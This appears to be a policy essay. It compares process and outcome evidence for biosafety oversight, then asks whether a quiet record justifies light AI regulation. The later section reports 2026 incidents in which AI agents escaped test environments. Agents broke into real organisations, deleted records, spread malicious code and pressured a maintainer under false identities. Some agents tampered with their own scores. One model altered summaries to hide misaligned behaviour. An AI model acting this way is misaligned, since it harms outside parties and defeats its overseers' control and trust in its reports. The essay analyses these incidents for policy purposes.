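US agencies commonly value the prevention of one death at more than $10 million. A rule that halved the risk would therefore have been worth about $18 million a year for each laboratory on Gryphon's figures, and $10 billion on Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Even the lower amount is probably more than such a rule would have cost, unless the rule also blocked valuable research. Light rules for these laboratories were clearly proportionate only if the risk was close to Fouchier's estimate, which assumed that all the safeguards fail independently.

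## Evidence that would test oversight directly

Whether light rules for the flu laboratories were proportionate depends partly on how well their safeguards work, and regulators can test that without waiting for a pandemic. A regulator could visit a laboratory unannounced, hand a worker a card saying that a needle has just gone through her glove, and see whether she reports the accident and goes into isolation.

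The drill would produce process evidence, which shows whether a safeguard works when somebody tries it. A record without disasters is outcome evidence, which shows only how things turned out. For a smoke alarm, years without a fire are outcome evidence, while pressing the test button produces process evidence. On many models, though, the button checks the battery and the siren but not whether smoke would set off the alarm.

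### Twenty drills and sixteen years

Suppose the regulator runs the needle drill once at each of 20 laboratories, and all 20 workers report the accident and isolate. Suppose also that the drill succeeds 99% of the time under strong oversight and 70% of the time under weak oversight. If the drills are independent, the chances of 20 successes are:

strong oversight: 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

weak oversight: 0.70^20 ≈ 0.0008

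The likelihood ratio is about 1,000, so someone who was 50% confident that the oversight is strong should now be 99.9% confident. In the earlier illustration where disasters were rare whatever governments did, the absence of disasters had a ratio of only 1.09 and raised confidence from 50% to 52%.

The drills are more informative because weak oversight would probably fail at least one of them. Even a single test can provide more evidence than a long period without disasters if it is hard enough. If strong oversight passes 95% of the time and weak oversight 10%, one pass has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. A record like synthetic biology's has a ratio of 1.09, so we would need about 26 of them in a row, or more than four centuries without a disaster, to get as much evidence.

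Twenty successes are much less impressive if the weak safeguard is only slightly weak:

| How often the weaker safeguard works | Chance that it succeeds 20 times in a row | Likelihood ratio in favour of a safeguard that works 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | About 1,000 |
| 90% | 12% | 6.7 |
| 95% | 36% | 2.3 |

By the rule of three, 20 successes with no failures put an upper limit of about 15% on the failure rate. It would take about 300 drills to show that the safeguard fails less than 1% of the time. A government could run that many in a year or two, whereas the fourteen flu laboratories would need 214 years without a pandemic to rule out even the highest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's pandemic rates.

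The drills may not be independent, though. If one company trained the staff of all 20 laboratories and taught them how to pass, the 20 successes might provide little more evidence than one. A worker holding a card also has nothing to be embarrassed about, so the student in St. Louis who grazed her finger and went home without telling anyone might have passed the drill easily.

Nor would the drills show that isolation has ever prevented an epidemic. The harm that a safeguard prevents depends on three things:

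*harm prevented = number of dangerous events × chance that the safeguard stops one × harm that each would have caused*

Process evidence, such as the result of a drill, shows only whether a safeguard works. If no worker has ever caught an engineered flu virus, even a perfect isolation procedure has prevented nothing. A claim that oversight prevented a disaster therefore also needs evidence that something dangerous happened. But the regulator can repeat the drill next year with new staff and new viruses, which makes process evidence much better than an old safety record for judging whether the same oversight will be adequate in future.

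### Five kinds of check

| Check | What it measures | Who does it now | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Whether equipment, records and plans meet a standard | US select agent inspectors, among others | What staff do when no inspector is there |
| Unannounced tests | Whether a safeguard works when someone tries it | Researchers and non-profit groups, for DNA suppliers | Dangers that the testers did not think of |
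| Complete incident reports, with a count of lab-years | How often accidents happen | NIH and the select agent programme collect reports, but the reports are incomplete | Accidents that nobody noticed |
| Blood tests of staff | Infections, including unnoticed ones | Some individual laboratories | Infections that leave no lasting trace in the blood |
| Published audits | Whether the overseers do their own job | The Government Accountability Office, from time to time | Whatever auditors cannot see or may not publish |

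Incident reports depend on honest staff. *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, recommends a no-fault system in which industry and universities could report concerns without being blamed for them.

Blood tests would help detect accidents that nobody noticed. If they raised the probability of detecting an escape from 20% to 90%, the upper limit on the escape rate after 210 lab-years without a detected escape would fall from 7.1% to 1.6%. The tests would be harder to interpret for flu, because many workers have antibodies from vaccines or ordinary flu. The laboratory would have to store a blood sample from each worker before the research began and compare later samples with it.

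A regulator could also estimate how likely inspections are to detect a fault by sending two teams to the same laboratories without letting them compare notes. Suppose the first team finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The first team found two-thirds of the faults that the second team found. If it found two-thirds of all the faults, there are 30 in total. The teams found 25 between them, so about five remain undetected. The true number is probably higher, since a fault that is hard for one team to see is usually hard for the other.

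The Government Accountability Office's audit of pathogens that had survived attempts to kill them was a second count of this kind.

### Inside a select agent inspection

The select agent programme does the most thorough regular checks of US laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) describes how it works. A laboratory registers for each listed pathogen it wants to use, and inspectors visit before the work begins. The laboratory must have plans for preventing theft, protecting its workers and responding to accidents. Inspectors return every three years, when the registration is due for renewal, and when the laboratory wants to add a pathogen or has had a serious breach. They also make spot checks, often unannounced.

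By 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, the programme had suspended or revoked about ten registrations. By late 2021 it had also prevented about ten experiments of a kind it treats as potentially hazardous, such as making a pathogen resistant to drugs.

These numbers are better evidence of prevention than the lack of an epidemic, because they count particular laboratories and experiments that somebody stopped. But we cannot tell from them how many of those laboratories would have had an accident, or how many equally careless ones passed. Three former CDC officials told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that registration was very effective, but all three had worked as inspectors and were judging their own programme.

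The programme's main weakness is its list of pathogens. Inspectors work from checklists for pathogens already known to be dangerous, so a newly engineered organism can be more dangerous than anything on the list and not be covered. The list may also rank pathogens badly. In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) complained to a US Senate committee that the 1918 flu virus was not in the programme's top tier, although pathogens with no chance of causing a pandemic were treated more strictly. He thinks the rules give too much weight to researchers' safety and too little to everyone else's.

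Canada keeps a list of pathogens but also requires a licence for potentially dangerous work with new engineered ones, for which the laboratory has to assess the risks and plan how to control them. Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer this system, but they admit that even well-informed experts disagree about the danger of a pathogen that does not exist yet. An inspector can check physical security, such as whether a freezer is locked, much more reliably than a laboratory's forecast of that danger.

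Synthetic cells, which researchers assemble from molecules to imitate living cells, fit the list even less well. The National Academies explain in their 2026 report that many designs fall between a chemical system and an organism, so some come under chemical safety rules instead of biosafety rules. Researchers may not know how long the newest designs would persist in the environment or whether anyone could detect them there.

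### The order that should have been stopped

DNA suppliers have faced a more direct test. Esvelt told the senators that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled an order that screening should have stopped, in a test that his team at MIT ran with the FBI's approval.

The suppliers' trade group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, called the study misleading. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports the consortium's reply that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the DNA and the customer correctly. This is hard to reconcile with Esvelt's testimony that nothing about the customer suggested a legitimate need for the DNA. He did agree that the suppliers had broken no law.

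If the consortium is right about its members, the result is in one way more worrying, because it means suppliers can follow their procedures correctly and still send the DNA. We also can't tell from the number of filled orders why each supplier sent the DNA. Suppliers that missed the danger need better software, but those that noticed it and trusted the customer need better checks on customers.

The result weakens the case that screening explains the absence of attacks. Only two of the 38 suppliers stopped the order. If many skilled attackers had placed similar orders since 2010, most would have received their DNA. More likely, few people tried, or those who did failed at some other step.

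But the test does not show that an attack was close, since an attacker with the right DNA still has to make a virus and then a weapon. The 38 results were also not independent, because one team of specialists designed all the orders and many suppliers use similar screening methods. The same suppliers might well stop a cruder attempt by people without that expertise.

The test could not measure deterrence. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* argues that screening could work well with roughly 80% of suppliers taking part, provided that outsiders don't know which ones. A would-be attacker who fears that any supplier might report him may never place an order. Testers therefore have a reason to publish the overall failure rate without naming the suppliers that failed.

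A later test was more encouraging. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft, several DNA companies and other organisations reported that AI design tools could help people get past some screening software. The researchers also helped to develop a patch, and in a second test the patched software flagged 97% of the dangerous orders. The first test exposed a fault that could be repaired before anyone was known to have exploited it, whereas evidence from outcomes can reveal a fault only after someone has exploited it.

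Official testing has barely started. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests for screening, but the department had not produced any when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The industry's working group recommended a shared set of test sequences in 2024, and Epstein and colleagues report that the group's successor had not issued one by June 2026. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the engineering biology research consortium EBRC, describes a privately funded plan to test suppliers in 2024 and 2025 with different kinds of customer and levels of risk.

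### Tightening after a quiet record

The United States and the European Union are moving towards binding rules, so they presumably don't regard the absence of disasters as proof that voluntary screening is enough. The table is based on Epstein and colleagues' account of the UK and the EU, and on a summary of a US bill in the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

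| Place | Measure | Who it covers | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Researchers must buy from approved sellers | Federally funded researchers | Starts on 5 November 2026 |
| United States | A Senate bill would make sellers screen orders and customers | All gene synthesis companies | Introduced in January 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance on screening and record-keeping | Suppliers, users and makers of DNA-making machines | Published in October 2024 |
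| European Union | The proposed Biotech Act would require screening by law | Suppliers of risky DNA and of DNA-making machines | Proposed in December 2025, still under consideration in June 2026 |

US policy has confused even the people who have to follow it. In 2024 the White House published a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that declared their own compliance. President Trump rescinded it in May 2025 and asked for a replacement within about three months, but none had appeared a year later. Researchers disagreed about whether the older voluntary guidance from 2023 was still in effect.

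Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, writes that from 13 October a federal standard will require companies to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. He says the promised guidance has not appeared. The October date resembles a deadline in the rescinded framework, so the new policy may have revived part of that framework.

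The biotechnology commission wants tighter rules and less duplication. Several agencies now inspect the same laboratories and ask the same questions on different timetables. The commission recommends a single new body, probably in the Department of Commerce, to enforce DNA screening, modernise the select agent programme and license all laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4. It would also test equipment, look for weaknesses in the rules and run a channel for whistleblowers.

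*Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security*, a paper by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, proposes regular exercises to check that companies have adopted screening and to find where it fails.

The commission also complains that the government does not routinely evaluate whether its existing tools work, so nobody knows how much safety the country gains from them or how much innovation it loses. We can't learn either from the absence of disasters alone, whether the rules are strict or light.

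The National Academies report is more cautious. It warns that divided responsibility leaves gaps and overlaps, and it describes oversight as valuable at every stage of research, from the decision to start a project to the publication of its results.

Neither body treats the lack of a disaster as a reason to relax. The closest arguments come from individuals. Popular Science's *It’s easier than ever to make DNA from scratch*, from about 2023, quotes the biosecurity scholar Milton Leitenberg, who said that after billions of dollars of US preparation "the real bioterrorists" had still not made anything. He considers laboratory accidents a far greater risk. Epstein and colleagues describe a school of thought that regards screening requirements as largely for show, because universities already supervise the research. The virologist Angela Rasmussen thinks Esvelt exaggerates how many people could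 build a virus, but she still considers screening worthwhile.

Screening let a lot through in the supplier test, yet nobody attacked, so it may well have been unnecessary in the past. A sceptic could use this to argue for relaxing the rules, but the past is a poor guide to the future if the remaining steps in an attack are getting easier.

Supporters of binding rules tend to rely on process evidence for the same reason. IFP says two decades of voluntary measures have not produced enough coverage or effectiveness, and it cites tests of suppliers rather than attacks. In the Foundation for American Innovation's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, researchers and technology developers ask legislators to act because of the harm a malicious customer could cause.

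### When the paperwork is perfect

All these checks can turn into paperwork. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* warns that the new US rules may overburden under-resourced institutions and produce oversight that looks thorough but adds little protection. Laboratories that know an inspector's checklist can attend to the items on it and neglect the rest.

DNA screening has already shown that suppliers can comply on paper and still perform poorly. A 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that compliance with the voluntary guidance was widespread. Nine years later, nearly all the suppliers in Esvelt's test filled the order. The two findings concern different years and partly different companies, but a single company could comply with the guidance and still fail the test, because the guidance called for a screening procedure and the test checked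 whether that procedure worked.

James Diggans, who then chaired the suppliers' consortium, told Popular Science that no outside body checked how well a company's system worked, and that companies that spent little on security had an unfair competitive advantage. A rule that accepts a company's own declaration leaves that advantage in place, so ARI wants independent assessors to test suppliers with both suspicious sequences and suspicious customers. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest similar remedies for inspections, including more unannounced visits and checklists that change often or stay secret.

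Unpredictable tests are harder to game, but they can still measure the wrong thing. Researchers could check this for laboratories by comparing inspection scores with infection counts. Suppose inspectors score 100 laboratories over ten years. If the 50 with the best scores had 5 infections in 500 lab-years and the other 50 had 15, the scores probably measure something relevant to infection risk. If both groups had 10, the inspectors may be checking the wrong things. The researchers would need blood tests or some other independent count, because laboratories that hide infections might also get good scores.

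Nobody can validate DNA screening against real attacks, because there have been no known attacks with synthetic DNA. Testers have to use orders that resemble what they judge a real attacker would send.

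## Whether a quiet record could validate light-touch oversight of AI

Governments that oversee AI also have to judge safeguards against disasters that have not happened, and some writers look to biotechnology for guidance. RAND compared AI with genetic engineering, nuclear technology, the internet and encryption, and noted that people already use such analogies to justify their proposals for governing AI.

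### One record, opposite lessons

Hardly anyone argues outright that light oversight kept biotechnology safe and would therefore keep AI safe. *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI* (Rogers, 2023) comes closest. Rogers, who had covered the Asilomar conference as a journalist, was responding to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He writes that the rules from Asilomar "have worked well enough" and that in the fifty years since "we've had no genetic engineering disasters". He infers that we may have some time before any AI catastrophe, and he asks how many new laws AI needs when existing ones already cover cybercrime, privacy and racial bias.

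The synthetic biology precedent doesn't quite fit light-touch oversight, because the rules Rogers praises bind every institution that takes federal research money. He also concedes that AI is harder to regulate, since hundreds of private companies develop it. Much of his confidence comes from a separate argument. He holds that an AI would have to be conscious before it could threaten humanity by ignoring its creators' wishes, and that consciousness will prove as complicated as the genome did. That argument looks weaker now, because in 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without their operators intending it, and it made no difference whether the agents were conscious.

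Others cite biotechnology to argue for regulatory restraint without relying on its safety record. In The Hill's *What Dolly the sheep can teach us about regulating AI*, the nonprofit president Christopher Caine and the former biotechnology executive David Beier warn against overregulating AI and praise the "forbearance" that followed the discovery of genome editing, when scientists paused some research while self-regulation developed. Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta (2025) say in *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* that early rules for biotechnology and the internet were "targeted rather than blanket", which let both flourish. These are mainly arguments about growth, and an industry can grow quickly while its products are dangerous, as the car industry did before seat belts.

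Caine and Beier credit Senator Ted Kennedy with protecting biotechnology in Massachusetts from regulatory excess. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from Massachusetts, concluding that regulation "built" the future. In 1976, Cambridge argued over whether Harvard should build a recombinant DNA laboratory and asked a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, to decide. The board let the work proceed under safeguards much like those from Asilomar. According to the article, companies then settled in Cambridge because they knew the rules.

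Supporters of strict AI rules cite the safety record too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) credits the scientists' moratorium and graded containment rules with decades of research "without a single documented public health incident". Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* calls biotechnology a model for AI and concludes that the AI industry should agree on which research is hazardous and how to limit it. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* concludes that oversight and innovation can coexist.

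By the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower AI development, and the Asilomar precedent had become an argument for slowing down. Fountain (2026), in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research*, presented Asilomar as a case in which competing scientists had managed to stop together. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) welcomed the proposal but noted that the warnings, which used to come from scientists, now come from technology magnates.

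Miller, who wants lighter rules for biotechnology, says the regulatory burden on recombinant DNA was always out of proportion to its risk. By his account, the fifty years are a record of heavy regulation, while *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes them as a record of careful controls. Neither account provides a precedent for light-touch AI policy.

### A small field of public scientists

Quartz points out that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas most AI researchers work for private companies that keep secrets from their rivals. Observer calls recombinant DNA "a contained problem in a handful of laboratories", while AI is already in clinics, courts and classrooms.

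The size of a field matters because a few people can reach an agreement more easily than thousands. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke looked for cases in which private actors had restrained a risky technology themselves. He shortlisted only six that somewhat resembled AI, many of them from biotechnology, and he is wary of drawing causal conclusions from so few. But self-governance seemed easier in small fields and in fields that expected the government to intervene if they did nothing. The Asilomar scientists wanted to keep outsiders from writing their rules. If the threat of outside rules helped produce their restraint, a government that promises never to regulate AI cannot count on similar restraint from AI companies.

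A more recent example comes from mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Immune systems and antibiotics might not work against them. In December 2024 scientists, including some who had been trying to make such cells, urged their colleagues never to create one. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* lists five conditions that made the moratorium hold:

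- The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm.
- Investors had put no money into the dangerous work.
- There were few enough scientists to reach an agreement.
- No government was relying on a lead in the field to stay ahead of its rivals.
- The pioneers were willing to give up their own work.

AI plainly fails the second condition, and probably the fourth. The calls for a slowdown show that some AI leaders see the danger, but unlike the biologists, they had competitors and investors to consider.

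Some critics object to Asilomar as a model even for biology. According to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), the organisers left biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda and turned the rest into a technical problem that only biologists could discuss. It argues that technology companies now do the same with moral questions about AI. Blue and Hogan (2024) make a similar complaint about the AI principles from an invitation-only conference at Asilomar in 2017. If these critics are right, biotechnology's clean record mainly covers the accidents that scientists chose to discuss. An AI industry that defined its own risks could likewise have a clean record on those risks while handling all others poorly.

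### Break-ins, but no mass casualties

The analogy with biotechnology is therefore weak support for light rules. AI might still build up its own quiet record, but an argument from that record would depend on the same five premises. The first, that no major incident has happened, already needs qualification.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in what it believed were sealed environments. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that agents that were meant to work separately shared discoveries and divided the work, and that some tried to interfere with their own scores.

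Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests, and it added a fourth incident in September. The models had internet access in the tests by mistake. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, one model mistook a real business for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed.

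Nobody has established that any of these incidents killed anyone, and AI's record would still be free of major incidents under a definition as strict as the one for synthetic biology. The 2026 record is not quiet, however, if the definition includes unauthorised break-ins by AI agents. Anyone who says that "nothing has gone wrong with AI" needs to use one definition consistently. The strict definition leaves the record quiet, but it covers only rare events, and a few quiet years provide the least evidence about those.

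The break-ins are better seen as precursors, like bites and needle accidents in a laboratory. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described them as "significant loss of control events". OpenAI attributed its agents' behaviour to their attempts to solve the test. Both descriptions can be right, since an agent can escape its operator's control while pursuing the goal the operator gave it. The incidents are strong evidence that companies' containment can fail, but much weaker evidence that an AI could resist a determined attempt to shut it down.

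As with laboratory accidents, it matters what prevented worse harm. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and some of the usual safeguards switched off. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised action in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, who had no part in the test, was the last safeguard and was alert enough to refuse.

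The testers deliberately created unusual conditions, so the 8% doesn't measure how often the products people buy fail. Counts of public reports have a different flaw. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August, the highest rate it had recorded. But people may have reported more in those weeks because the Hugging Face affair had prompted them to look for incidents.

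### Seventy days of silence

Premise 2, that we would know about an incident, fails in a particular way for AI. Incidents often do become known, but months late.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When news of it got out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July | 3 to 5 days |
| An OpenAI agent opens Medicare files in Australia | 18 June | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September | 84 days |
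| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | At least 3 months for the earliest |
| A Gemini model enters companies' systems | May | Google confirmed it in September | About 4 months |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reaches an outsider's system | January | Anthropic disclosed it in September | About 8 months |

By 1 July, at least one incident in each of the last four rows had happened, but none was public, so anyone who praised the industry's safety record that day would have been wrong.

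The fastest disclosure in the table came from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced the break-in before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. If Hugging Face had been less watchful, OpenAI might have taken longer to look.

The incident that took longest to find shows that a search made in good faith can miss things. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic used an AI agent to search 141,000 transcripts of its tests. The search found three incidents but missed one from January, which came to light in August while staff were assembling transcripts for METR, the organisation that tests AI systems. The search therefore found three of the four known incidents, or 75%, and its true detection rate could be lower because there may be others that nobody has found.

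IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a larger sample. Manifold, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators did not intend. The median delay before disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully explained the root cause in only 24% of cases and named the exact model and version in 12%.

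To see what such a delay does to a recent record, suppose that incidents happen at a steady rate, that all of them eventually come out, and that the chance of an incident still being secret halves every 70 days. After *t* days, that chance is

½^(*t* ÷ 70).

Averaging over all the days in a period gives the share of its incidents that the public already knows about:

| Period just ended | Share of its incidents already public |
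|---|---|
| 30 days | 13% |
| 90 days | 34% |
| 180 days | 53% |
| 365 days | 73% |

A quiet month is therefore almost worthless as evidence on the day it ends. The real shares are probably lower, because Manifold could count only disclosed incidents. Its list omits any break-in from September 2026 that companies won't reveal until December, and any incident they never reveal.

AI companies have a great advantage over laboratories, which don't film every use of a needle. A company can store transcripts of what its agents did and search them again months later, which is how Anthropic found the fourth incident. The transcripts help only if they are accurate and somebody reads them. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, altered summaries during training in ways that covered up mistakes or misaligned behaviour.

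In that September disclosure, OpenAI called its earlier ones "ad hoc" and announced a framework for faster, regular reports. On 18 November it made another disclosure under the framework, revealing that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The incident had happened only a few weeks earlier, so the delay was shorter than most in the table. But OpenAI still decides what to publish, whereas a laboratory that loses a listed pathogen must tell the government immediately.

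### A billion uses a day

Premise 3 is that ineffective oversight would probably have led to an incident. People use AI so often that this can be a safe assumption for common harms.

Consider a hypothetical service that answers a billion questions a day. If, under weak oversight, one answer in ten million injured somebody, for instance through bad advice about medicines, there would be 100 injuries a day. Even if only one injury in a thousand became public, there would be about 36 public cases a year, and the chance of none would be practically zero. A year without a public case would therefore be excellent evidence that the injury rate was lower than one in ten million.

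If weak oversight led to one catastrophe every twenty years on average, the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT would still have had an 82% chance of passing without one. If good oversight made a catastrophe impossible, four quiet years would be only 1.2 times as likely under good oversight as under weak oversight.

Counting uses instead of years does not make a quiet record stronger evidence of safety. At a billion uses a day, a service has about 1.5 trillion uses in four years. If none causes a catastrophe, the rule of three puts the risk at no more than about two in a trillion per use. But at 365 billion uses a year, that limit still allows 0.75 catastrophes a year, or three every four years, which is the same limit the rule gives when applied to the four years directly.

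The uses are also not independent, because millions of people may be talking to copies of one model, and every copy has the same flaws. Most conversations are irrelevant to the gravest risks. A billion requests for recipes are not evidence of what an agent would do with access to a company's servers.

Some writers add other technologies to the sample. The Cato Institute's *Why AI overregulation could kill world's next tech revolution* says that in every historical case the benefits of a feared technology "dwarfed" its downsides. This gives some reason for optimism about AI's ordinary effects. But no list of historical cases could include a technology that had ended civilisation, and few of the technologies on such lists could have ended it.

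Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* counts failed predictions of disaster instead. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century, because of nuclear war. A sceptic might have given survival a 99% chance, compared with Russell's 25%, so our survival favours the sceptic by about four to one. That is a fair reason to trust Russell less, but it is less clear why it should discredit people who study AI, especially when some of them correctly predicted that agents would evade their operators' controls.

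### Last year's models

A laboratory that studied H5N1 in 2012 can study the same strain today, but AI companies replace their models within months. Premise 5, that the old conditions still hold, is therefore much harder to satisfy for AI.

METR measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that this length has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates of the doubling time from the UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and from Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), are closer to four months. Task length would grow eightfold in a year if it doubled every four months, and about seventeenfold if it doubled every 89 days.

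METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut these figures by up to 20% for recent models. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by the spring. The tasks mostly involve software, and a model's danger does not necessarily grow in proportion to the length of the programming tasks it can do.

If danger grew in proportion to the horizon, doubling every four months, the entire history of AI would contain only as much exposure as 5.8 months (4 ÷ ln 2) at today's level. A record without any catastrophe would then be compatible with about six catastrophes a year from now on. Nobody believes the rate is that high, but ruling it out takes other evidence. If the danger appears only above some threshold of ability, the years before models reached that threshold provide no evidence about it.

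Such evidence can go out of date quickly. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, noted that experts had warned in 2023 that chatbots would make bioterrorism easy, and that studies had since found little or no added risk. ITIF took this as a lesson about premature regulation. The lesson was reasonable for the 2023 proposals, such as a ban on openly publishing the most capable models, which would have been hard to undo. But one of the studies tested GPT-4, which has a task horizon of about three and a half minutes by METR's measurements. The task horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about twelve hours, roughly 200 times as long. Tests of GPT-4 therefore cannot show whether the 2024 finding still holds, though it may for novices in a laboratory.

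Slow disclosure makes this worse. Eight months passed between Opus 4.6's January incident and its disclosure. If the task horizon doubles every four months, it would have quadrupled in that time, and the public would have been learning how well a company had contained models with a quarter of the latest models' task horizon.

### Rules too new to judge

Suppose that 2027 passes without a serious AI incident. To credit light-touch oversight, we would first have to say which oversight we mean. We would then need premise 4, that this oversight was the reason no serious incident occurred.

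The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The European Union has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models since August, but the National Law Review reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 at the earliest. Illinois has a law on AI audits. On 16 October three US agencies published voluntary practices for what they call control incidents, in which a highly capable agent seriously oversteps its limits without anyone directing it to.

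The same few companies are subject to most of these measures, and they sell much the same models everywhere. If a company improves its containment to satisfy European regulators, its American customers benefit too, and people may credit the White House accord. Companies also have their own reasons to improve, since they can lose customers and face lawsuits after a break-in by their agents.

Companies may also start to report more, which could hide an improvement, as it could in laboratories. If the new measures cut the true rate by a third but double the share that companies report, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's count would rise from 11.3 a day to about 15. If companies became more secretive, the count could fall while the true rate rose.

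The clearest evidence so far is from before most of these measures took effect. The break-ins of January to July happened when US companies were largely following their own safety policies. The break-ins make it hard to claim that self-regulation was working well, though they don't show that stricter rules would have prevented them.

A better test would start the audits at different times for different companies and run the same containment exercise at all of them before and after. The results would at least show whether audited companies got better at keeping agents inside their sealed environments.

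### The case that needs no record

The most serious arguments for light rules do not depend on a quiet record. Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, objects that precautionary rules treat new algorithms as "guilty until proven innocent". He would let people build what they like until somebody shows that it causes harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law should not try to keep up with technology, partly because companies may capture the regulators, and defends restraint as a condition of freedom and equal justice.

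According to Sooran's summary in *Cochrane's Law*, the economist John Cochrane would wait to regulate AI until we have experience of what it does and what harm it causes. *Reason* quotes another economist, Robin Hanson, who asks why anyone should design controls before they know how the systems will fail. Rules written too early may address the wrong danger, and they are difficult to repeal once large companies have adapted to them. The case for waiting assumes that people can learn from mistakes and correct them in time, but not that AI is already safe.

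Other industries did learn by trial and error, but people died in the process. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts that US drug makers needed approval before selling a medicine only after one product killed more than 100 people in 1937, and that aviation standards rose sharply after accidents such as the Grand Canyon collision of 1956. Trial and error is tolerable when an error kills a hundred people and the survivors can change the law, but it fails if the first serious error is a pandemic or an irreversible loss of control.

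The history of aviation also shows that an industry need not wait for a catastrophe before supporting regulation. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, industry leaders championed the 1926 law that made some certification compulsory because they thought aviation would never fully succeed as a business unless the federal government raised safety standards. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a biological precedent, the select agent programme, which requires a licence for dangerous research but not for other research. They would take the same approach to AI, with risk assessments for dangers not on any checklist, and would consider slowing development where nobody can assess the risk reliably. They admit that governments have found it difficult to hire people with the expertise to inspect AI companies.

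Hanson's argument now partly supports adding controls. In 2023 he thought that future systems might "display new failure modes", and that we might want new controls once they did. Some of those failures have now happened, and investigators have described them in detail, so there is less reason to wait for more experience, at least with agents that can attack computer systems. He still has a good case for waiting with chatbots that draft letters, because their harms are mostly common enough to notice and small enough to repair.

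People who favour trial and error should support compulsory incident reports most strongly, because others cannot learn from an error that a company keeps to itself. A duty to report would leave companies free to build what they like. The paperwork would burden small firms more than large ones, but the organisations whose systems Anthropic's and Google's models entered might have preferred a reporting duty to months of silence.
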